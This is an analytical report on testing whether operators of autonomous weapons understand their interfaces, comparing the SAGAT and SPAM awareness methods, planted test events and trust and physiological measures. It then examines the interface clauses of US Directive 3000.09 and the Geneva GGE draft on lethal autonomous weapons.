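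*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) summarizes what soldiers wanted from the controls. They preferred a single platform for flying, targeting and firing, with a visual display and a joystick or game-style controller. They doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. Soldiers most often asked for a weapon that was simple and reliable and didn't slow the unit down. They also wanted a kill switch and a way to control the weapon's lethality that wasn't a burden to use.

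These answers are a better guide to soldiers' concerns than to which display works best. Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their questions did not clearly separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons, and that many answers were speculation about weapons the soldiers had never used. Respondents listed network connectivity among the likely weaknesses, and a remote kill switch also needs a connection. In March 2025, Mezzacappa still listed override functions and targeting displays for delayed communications as planned work.

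## Testing whether operators know what the weapon is doing

Surveys like the US Army's show what soldiers want on a screen, but not what they would learn from it. A readout, alarm or other part of the interface works only if the operator learns something true from it in time to act.

Operators' own ratings of how well they understood the situation are a poor guide to what they knew, though asking for them is the easiest test. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) drew together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found that self-ratings mostly don't match what people know when tested. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who have just done well may rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

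An operator can perform well without knowing what the weapon is doing. For example, one who approves every attack will do well as long as the software is right. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance. Researchers therefore test awareness with questions that have right and wrong answers.

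### Freezing the screen or timing the answer

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley proposed in 1988. It works like this:

1. Researchers list what the operator needs to know and write questions about it.
2. The operator starts a simulated task. At a moment the operator can't predict, the simulation freezes and the screens go blank.
3. The operator answers several questions about what is present, what it means and what will happen next.
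4. The simulation resumes until the next freeze.
5. Researchers compare the answers with those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* reports a flight-simulator experiment in which participants answered 38 questions over six pauses in the simulation. They had to turn away to write their answers, so they couldn't see the flight displays.

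The questions take a lot of preparation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, each must be relevant and clear, and have an answer that is plainly right or wrong. Timing also matters, because people who know when a test is coming can check the facts just before it. In a military training exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, questions appeared on the command staff's screens at two set times each day.

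The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The simulation keeps running and the screens stay on:

1. A signal, such as a ringing phone, tells the operator that a question is waiting.
2. The operator takes the question when ready.
3. The researcher asks it and starts a timer.
4. The operator may look at the screens before answering, and the researcher records the answer and the time it took.

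A quick correct answer counts as a sign of better awareness than a slow one. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried both methods on 12 air traffic control instructors. Some questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and others were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would come into conflict. With SPAM, the instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and about 4 more to answer.

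### Endsley's comparison and the case for SPAM

In 2021 Endsley published a comparison of the two methods across many earlier studies. Her measure of sensitivity was the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that the researchers had predicted, for example between two displays. Moens and colleagues report these results:

| Result | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected a predicted difference | 85.5% | 64% |
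| Studies that found the questions harmed performance or added to workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

SAGAT's sensitivity rose from 85.5% to 94% when only the 64 studies that used it as intended were counted, meaning those with enough participants and a separate analysis for each question or level of awareness. The 85.5% figure is still the fairer one to compare with SPAM's 64%, because larger samples would make any method look more sensitive.

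These figures favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it, and the figures rest on the assumption that every predicted difference is real. If two displays were in fact equally good, a method that correctly found no difference would be scored as having failed. Other reviews disagree about whether freezes are harmless, and some found that stopping a task can affect performance and alter awareness itself.

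SPAM's defenders object to what SAGAT counts as knowledge. Durso and colleagues argue that a controller doesn't need to memorize an aircraft's call sign, only to know where to find it. Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, likewise distinguish information that operators keep in their heads from information they leave on the display and can quickly find. On this view, when SAGAT blanks the screen, it removes part of what the operator knows and tests memory instead. Endsley's comparison found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is evidence against the claim that SAGAT tests memory but doesn't address the argument that knowing where to look is a form of knowledge.

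SPAM lets operators put off a question until they are less busy. When they do, the test misses the moments when awareness is most likely to fail.

The experiment by Durso and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute. Together with ratings of workload, SAGAT answers accounted for 74% of the variation in how much work the controllers left unfinished, while SPAM accounted for about 13%. When the researchers tried to predict an expert's assessment of the controllers, SPAM accounted for 53% of the variation and SAGAT for 14%. All four figures are unreliable because the experiment had only 12 participants and used a statistical procedure that selects whichever variables fit best.

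For weapons, the strongest argument for blanking the screen comes from the Vincennes, where several of the crew believed the airliner was descending and didn't check its altitude on their consoles. If they had been asked about the altitude using SPAM, they would have looked at the readout and probably answered correctly, so the question would have corrected the false belief it was supposed to measure. With SAGAT, the screen would have been blank and they would have had to answer from what they already believed.

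SPAM is more useful for the time budget. If operators need 12 seconds to find out whether a stop command can still reach a weapon, designers need to know that, even if every operator answers correctly. A sensible test programme would use both methods, in separate runs.

### Seven questions for a road patrol

*Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes a practical way to write the questions. The researchers broke the controllers' job into steps, noted what controllers had to perceive, understand or predict at each step, and wrote questions to match. The table uses a similar method for the patrol example, with an invented situation for each step. The operator answers with the screens blank.

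| Step | Awareness question | True answer | Revealing wrong answer | Fault it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | How much civilian traffic does the plan assume? | Little, from an old survey | "A market day's worth" | The display hides the plan's assumptions |
| Find | Which part of the road can the sensors not see? | Three kilometres in fog | "None" | Unsearched road looks the same as empty road |
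| Fix | What else might track 12 be, according to the software? | A civilian lorry | "Nothing else" | The display shows only the top category |
| Track | Is track 12 the vehicle you were following five minutes ago? | No, the software switched vehicles at a junction | "Yes" | The track number stayed the same, with no alert |
| Target | Where will the vehicle be when the weapon arrives? | Beside a queue at the checkpoint | "On open road" | The map shows only present positions |
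| Engage | Would a stop command reach the weapon now? | No, the link is down | "Yes" | The stop button still looks ready |
| Assess | Has anyone checked whether the strike harmed civilians? | No | "Yes, and it didn't" | "Not assessed" looks like "no harm" |

One operator's wrong answer may be their own mistake, but if most operators give the same wrong answer, the display is the more likely cause. Suppose 20 operators take the test. On each of six questions, 17 answer correctly, but only 5 correctly answer the question about the stop command. Operators who didn't know the answer and guessed "yes" or "no" would score that low only about 2% of the time, so something on the screen is probably misleading them.

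An overall score would hide this:

(6 × 17 + 5) ÷ (7 × 20) = 107 ÷ 140 ≈ 76%

Three-quarters of the operators thought they could stop a weapon that was out of contact, but a reader of the report would see a respectable score of 76%. The designers could add a "no link" label to the button and repeat the test with new operators. If the score on the question about stopping the weapon rises and the other scores stay about the same, the label probably worked.

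Operators should also state how sure they are of each answer, because someone who is wrongly certain that the link works has no reason to check it. The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, a variant of SAGAT, records both accuracy and confidence. In one study that Moens and colleagues cite, people who rated their own awareness highly tended to be more confident in their answers but less accurate.

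The questions need to cover the future as well as the present. In the experiment by Durso and colleagues, four controllers who did well on questions about the present but badly on those about the future left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with 8 for two controllers with the opposite pattern. Six people are too few to prove much, but a weapon operator could plausibly make the same mistake by following a vehicle's position in detail without noticing where it is heading.

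If several people share the job, each should answer separately. Moens and colleagues report that the overlap between team members' SAGAT answers predicted how well the team performed. But agreement is only good if the team's shared beliefs are true, and on the Vincennes they were not.

### Why attention falls, and planted events

A half-hour test reveals little about how well operators will pay attention in the fourth hour of a quiet watch. Psychologists have two main explanations for why attention falls during long monitoring. Watching closely may tire people, or a quiet screen may give them so little to do that their minds wander. After thousands of normal images, people also expect the next one to be normal and decide more quickly that it is.

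Airports deal with this by using software that adds the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray picture of a real bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, the software displays whether they caught or missed the test image. Supervisors can then measure the detection rate, and screeners get something to find and feedback they would almost never get from real bombs. However, the rate applies only to the kinds of threat in the image library, and screeners may learn to recognize the artificial images.

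Durso and colleagues planted errors in simulated air traffic, such as a pilot who repeated an instruction wrongly or didn't follow it. The instructors, who averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control, noticed 50% of the errors when working alone and 54% when working with a colleague. The sessions lasted 30 minutes and the instructors had plenty to do, so boredom probably doesn't explain the errors they missed. Scores on two sets of awareness questions, SAGAT and SPAM, didn't predict how many errors a controller noticed when working alone, so such questions can't replace planting errors and counting how many people catch.

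Testers need roughly 100 events to measure a detection rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points. At one event an hour, a single operator would need 25 four-hour watches. This is feasible in a simulator, especially if testers combine results from several operators to judge a display rather than a person.

Planting test events in the interface of a live weapon is much more dangerous than planting test images in an airport baggage scanner, where a screener who is fooled delays a suitcase. An operator fooled by a false target may fire a real missile, as happened when Patriot radars produced a ghost track, and one fooled by a false warning about civilians may call off a defence against a real attack. A false track could also spread to other units over a data link. Engineers could reduce these risks by drawing test events on the screen without passing them to the weapon or the network.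 But the screen would then differ from what the weapon is doing, and the operator might have to act on what it shows at any moment.

Even if tests are perfectly isolated, operators who know that some alarms are tests may wait to see whether the next one is real. A five-second delay is harmless at an airport but could use up the time left to veto an attack.

It is safer to plant events in simulators, in replays of real watches and on weapons that are physically unable to fire. On a live watch, the interface could occasionally present a question about the real situation, such as which sensor is working badly. This puts nothing false on the screen, but answering takes attention. If operators responded as quickly as the participants in the experiment by Durso and colleagues, each question would take about 14 seconds from the first ring to the answer, so the software should hold questions back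 whenever a possible target appears.

### Measuring trust in an aircraft that flies itself

An operator can understand a display and still trust the machine too much or too little. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed software for close-range air combat, looked for signs of trust in pilots' behaviour. In flights with an L-29 jet, pilots did a battle-management task on a screen while software handled the flying. Researchers compared the time pilots spent on the task with the time they spent looking outside to check on the aircraft, because a pilot who trusts the software should look up less often.

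Measuring how often pilots look outside is better than asking them to rate their trust, since they may claim to trust software that they keep checking. But pilots may also look outside less because the task on the screen is too demanding. And more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. A better test would be to make the software fly worse on some flights, within safe limits, and see whether pilots check more often. If they look outside equally often on good and bad flights, their trust doesn't depend on how well the software is flying.

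Dideriksen, Avakian and Schnell (2022), in *Designing HMI for Mission Assessment of Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a project with a similar arrangement. Software flew the pilot's L-29 while the pilot directed up to four unmanned aircraft against cruise missiles. A system estimated the pilot's mental workload from heart signals on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 meant too little, 4 to 6 was best and 7 to 10 was too much. It then calculated "workload efficiency":

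Workload efficiency = performance score + 4 − workload

If two pilots perform equally well, one with a workload of 2 scores three points higher than one with a workload of 5, even though a 2 on the project's scale means the pilot has too little to do. Scoring someone who supervises a weapon this way could reward a dangerous state, because an operator who has stopped paying attention may also have a low workload. Dideriksen and colleagues listed a proper measure of situation awareness as future work.

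### Reading awareness from the body

Researchers have tried three physiological measures: eye movements, heart activity and brain signals. They can record these continuously, without interrupting the operator with questions. Eye movements can help software time its alerts, as in the drone experiment described earlier, but it is harder to show that physiological measures reveal what an operator knows.

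Eye tracking is the most common method. Moens and colleagues report that four of the ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. This is weak support, because a study that tries several eye measures is more likely to find a correlation by chance. In that review, the measures that correlated with awareness were mostly of where people looked and for how long, while blinking and pupil size did not correlate with it.

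Looking at something is also only the first level of awareness. The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes said the data had meant nothing to him. If an eye tracker had recorded him looking at the altitude readout, he would have appeared to know that the aircraft was climbing.

The results for the heart and brain come from very few studies. Average heart rate rose with SAGAT scores in two of three studies, but it also rises with workload. Electrical activity in the brain, recorded by EEG, correlated with awareness in all three studies that tested it. The samples tend to be small. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded EEG from 29 people and measured blood flow in the brain in 24, including while they monitored automation.

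A designer would need to know such a measure's error rate before connecting it to an alarm, and these correlations don't provide one. Moens and colleagues found that the reviews of physiological measures reported no reliability figures. Even a fairly good detector could be a nuisance. If it wrongly reported inattention in 5% of the minutes of an eight-hour watch, an operator who was attentive throughout would get 24 false alarms.

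Conditions outside the laboratory would probably make the errors worse. Changing light affects eye trackers, and glasses can make the trackers uncomfortable. Results also vary with age and eye colour, so the trackers need calibrating for each person. Poor conditions affect speech analysis too. In the project Dideriksen and colleagues describe, software transcribed speech with 90% accuracy in good conditions but 72% with oxygen masks and noisy radio.

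Another objection is that these systems monitor the soldier, which better sensors would not change. Dideriksen and colleagues intended theirs for selecting and training personnel as well as for designing interfaces. A pilot who knows that a heart reading may affect the next posting has reason to worry, and the worry could change the reading. Operators might also learn to glance at the right parts of the screen just so that the eye tracker records it. After a mistaken attack, a record of "low attention" could make it easy to blame the operator for a display that nobody could have watched for six hours.

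The argument for monitoring operators is that one who falls asleep endangers everyone near the weapon, and other people may not notice in time. This justifies a sensor that detects closed eyes or an empty chair and alerts someone to take over, but not a continuous score of each soldier's mental state. To compare displays, researchers can record volunteers in a simulator, remove their names and check the sensor readings against the volunteers' answers to awareness questions.

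## What rules require of the interface: the US directive and the Geneva draft

Even if a test shows that a display misleads its operators, the military can still field the weapon unless a rule requires it to act on the result. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. In Geneva, a group of government experts has drafted elements of an international agreement. Both texts call for an interface that operators can understand, but neither sets a standard for deciding whether they understand it.

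### Three clauses on the interface

Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, not law, and it binds the Pentagon and the armed services. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests in the last column of this table are suggestions, because the directive prescribes none for these clauses.

| What the interface must do | What the clause leaves undefined | What a tester could check |
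|---|---|---|
| Be "readily understandable to trained operators" | How much training, how many operators must understand it and under how much pressure | Whether operators can state what the weapon will do next if they do nothing |
| Provide "transparent feedback on system status" | Whether "status" includes the age of the data or the reasons for an identification | Whether operators notice when testers cut the link, change the mode or disable a sensor |
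| Provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | Which functions, how quickly, and whether this stops an attack under way | How long a stop takes, and how often it comes in time |

The example given for the first clause is an interface that shows which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. If Hawley is right that the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown did not realise that "ready" would fire a missile, the Patriot interface would have failed on this point.

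The second clause would have exposed less of the problem in the Tornado shootdown. The screen accurately showed that the software had classified the aircraft as an approaching missile, which arguably counts as transparent feedback on status, but it did not show the crew how broad the classification criteria were. Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but those personnel might be engineers at a test centre, and the operator might never see an explanation.

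The third clause concerns "system functions", and switching off a function does not necessarily recall a missile. The directive's glossary is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, which are autonomous weapons that an operator can override. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In effect, this sets a time limit for stopping the engagement, but the directive doesn't say how testers should measure it.

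Whether operators appear to have enough time depends on the measure used. Suppose 20 operators try to stop a simulated attack that becomes irreversible after 20 seconds. If 16 of them need 10 seconds and four need 30, the average is 14 seconds, which is within the limit even though four operators act too late.

(16 × 10 + 4 × 30) ÷ 20 = 14 seconds

The average is well within the limit, but one operator in five is too late. A usable standard would have to specify what share of operators must succeed and under what conditions.

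When nobody can override an autonomous weapon, the directive relies on a requirement that the weapon complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or obtain "additional operator input" before continuing. A weapon without a link can't obtain that input, so it would have to end the attack. But a weapon that loses contact while it is still within its time and area limits may continue.

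### Who checks, and when

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the second review, the officials verify that the interface meets all three clauses. They also verify that the interface, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgement.

The first review covers only whether the design includes the capabilities that commanders and operators need to exercise judgement. It does not mention the interface. This omission is a weakness, since *Machine Failing* blamed some of Patriot's problems on letting users test a system only when it was nearly finished. If officials discover before fielding that operators misread the display, they have to delay a finished weapon or accept it as it is.

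Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The largest exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks, provided the targets are objects, not people. Phalanx appears to qualify, as does Patriot when it defends a base. The exemption is understandable for weapons that have been in use for decades, but it also covers the kind of system whose operators failed to catch the errors of 2003. The service that develops an exempt weapon must still comply with the interface clauses, but the three officials do not have to verify that it has. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews for other weapons.

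The directive does address one failure in Patriot's history, in which test findings never reached the crews' training. It now requires the services to review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's limitations in realistic conditions.

They must also test later changes to a weapon to check that its "critical safety features" have not deteriorated. The directive doesn't specify whether a display counts as one. A software update that moved the stop button or renamed a mode could confuse trained operators, even if the weapon worked as before.

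Before fielding, weapons that go through the senior reviews must have a system in place to monitor changes in the environment, data and use. A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that the Pentagon does not always plan such monitoring clearly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the GAO surveyed 10 officials working on 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo.

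The survey does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, because not all the projects were weapons, some were at an early stage, and the memo is a separate document with less force. But the Pentagon has few people to help with such questions. According to KJZZ, the office that helps manage education on the guidelines was authorized to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

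### From the 2012 edition to the overdue update

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the 2023 edition kept the duty to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

The 2023 edition of the directive changed the definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of mistake the directive is meant to prevent. The 2012 wording, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quotes, covered force "resulting in damage to persons or objects that human operators did not intend" to target. The 2023 wording covers force "against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" to target. Read literally, the new definition includes an attack on the wrong vehicle even if the weapon misses, so a log that recorded only hits would leave out some of these mistakes.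 It also adds the commander's intentions, which an operator at a distant screen can follow only if the orders or the interface make them clear.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the Pentagon must then review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November, so it is unknown whether the interface clauses have changed. It could have issued a revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

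Two proposals for the update would affect what operators see. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify what counts as a "specific target group" in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A clear rule could require the interface to alert the operator that the group has broken up and prompt for a new decision.

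CSIS discusses treating the kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. If the Pentagon accepted this wider definition, the directive's interface clauses might also cover the headquarters screens on which staff review targets that software has proposed.

### What the Geneva draft asks for

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible new instrument.

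The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, has one line on the interface, which is that states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" to promote accountability and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. Unlike the US directive, the draft does not specify who must understand them, and the line does not mention feedback on system status. Several other provisions give more detail about what an operator would need. The second column of this table is an inference from them.

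| What the draft asks of states | What the interface would need |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks | A display of each limit and how much of it remains |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | A request to the operator before any such change |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a means for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | A stop command with confirmation, or a display of when the weapon will disable itself |
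| Test the weapon in realistic simulations and train its operators | The same display in tests and training as in use |
| Prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible | Evidence that helps operators find errors |
| Investigate incidents that may have broken the law | A record of what the weapon did and what the operator saw |

The "and/or" considerably weakens the provision on deactivation, because a state could comply with a weapon that destroys itself after six hours but has no stop command. An operator who saw the weapon approaching a bus in the first hour could not stop it.

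The Geneva draft is stronger on automation bias than the US directive, which does not mention it. Testers could check compliance with the draft's provision by planting wrong identifications in a simulation.

The draft's central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved this phrase in the December version from a part about existing humanitarian law to a part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The draft lists ways to ensure such judgement and control, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It does not specify whether this person must see each target or may finish the assessment before launch. Sari and the ICRC disagree on this question.

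Delegates kept editing the text until 4 September 2026, when the group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The adopted wording on interfaces may therefore differ from the December draft. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed the agreement.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the adoption that whether a system fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what the weapon "is intended" to do.

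Some weapons could fall into different categories under these two approaches. Tan describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Its operator reportedly makes the final decision on each attack, so its users run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. On the chair's reading, it would probably count as autonomous because it can operate without that decision. Capability seems the safer basis for designing an interface. If a change of setting can remove the need for the operator's approval, the operator needs to see which setting is active, as the Patriot crews did.

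### Four words missing from the draft

Delegations also disputed whether to delete the words "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". None of them appears in the December draft.

Other provisions keep part of their meaning. The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires, which covers much of what "predictable" would add. Testing should reveal how reliable a weapon is, although the draft does not require anyone to show the operator the results.

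"Explainable" would be the hardest of the four to turn into a useful rule. In the identification experiments described earlier, explanations often made people agree with software more readily without helping them catch its mistakes. A state could therefore meet the requirement with a display that made its operators less critical. A rule that explanations must help people detect errors would help operators more than one that only requires explanations.

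The removal of "traceable" is more serious. The draft provides for states to investigate possible violations, but not for weapons to record data like the tapes that the Vincennes investigators relied on. Even if the word had stayed, it would have needed a definition. In the Pentagon's AI principles, for instance, "traceable" means that personnel understand the technology and can audit how others developed it, which is different from keeping a log of each attack.

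Some militaries could probably accept these words, since the Department of Defense already applies principles called "traceable" and "reliable" to AI in its own weapons, and its directive also uses "explainable". A state might still resist them in an international text, because other governments could then ask it for proof. Turkey raised a related concern when it put on record that the final report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

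### Two more years

In November 2026 the convention's five-yearly review conference gave the group another two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

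The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) and a second Anews report. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once, as 163 states had urged in a UN committee the month before. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

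No treaty currently regulates these interfaces specifically, but the general law of war applies to every attack. The text the group writes in the next two years will depend partly on which idea of human control prevails.

**The United States** asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan cites an American statement from 2016 that deliberately left the phrase undefined, because the right level depends on the situation. This flexibility makes sense, since a gun that defends a ship from missiles needs a different interface from a weapon that searches a road for trucks. But a tester cannot fail a display for allowing too little judgement unless someone has decided how much that weapon needs. The standard would work better if each weapon's developers had to list the decisions its operator must be able to make, and then show in tests that operators could make them.

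**The ICRC** wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) also proposes allowing attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are used, whereas a civilian lorry becomes a military objective only through its use.

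These limits would leave less for the operator to judge from a screen. The weapon in the patrol example could not attack civilian lorries even if soldiers were using them, so nobody would have to work out from a video who was inside. The operator would still have to tell an army truck from a trader's lorry of the same model. A weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate before launch would remain prohibited even if the display showed those effects clearly afterwards. The ICRC therefore insisted that governments keep the prohibitions in the experts' report and not narrow its description of an autonomous weapon.

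**Stop Killer Robots** calls for "meaningful human control" and wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign welcomed the paragraph that mentions interfaces, but argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. On this view, the quality of the interface could decide whether a weapon is legal. A veto that operators lack the time or information to use, such as the one some Patriot crews had, would presumably not count as control.

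Tan points out that "meaningful" is no better defined than "appropriate". Its advantage is that it refers to whether the operator's control works in practice, which testers can investigate. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

Turkey joined the consensus on the experts' report but opposes a binding instrument. In its statement to the group, it said that "control" and "human judgment" should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understands the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorized. An interface that showed the operator everything before launch and nothing afterwards could satisfy this position.

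All of these standards are difficult to check from outside, as the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, shows. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. Tan notes that, according to STM, a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A log of who or what selected each target could settle the argument, but the December draft provides only for "internal mechanisms" of investigation, so a government with such a log would not have to show it to anyone else.
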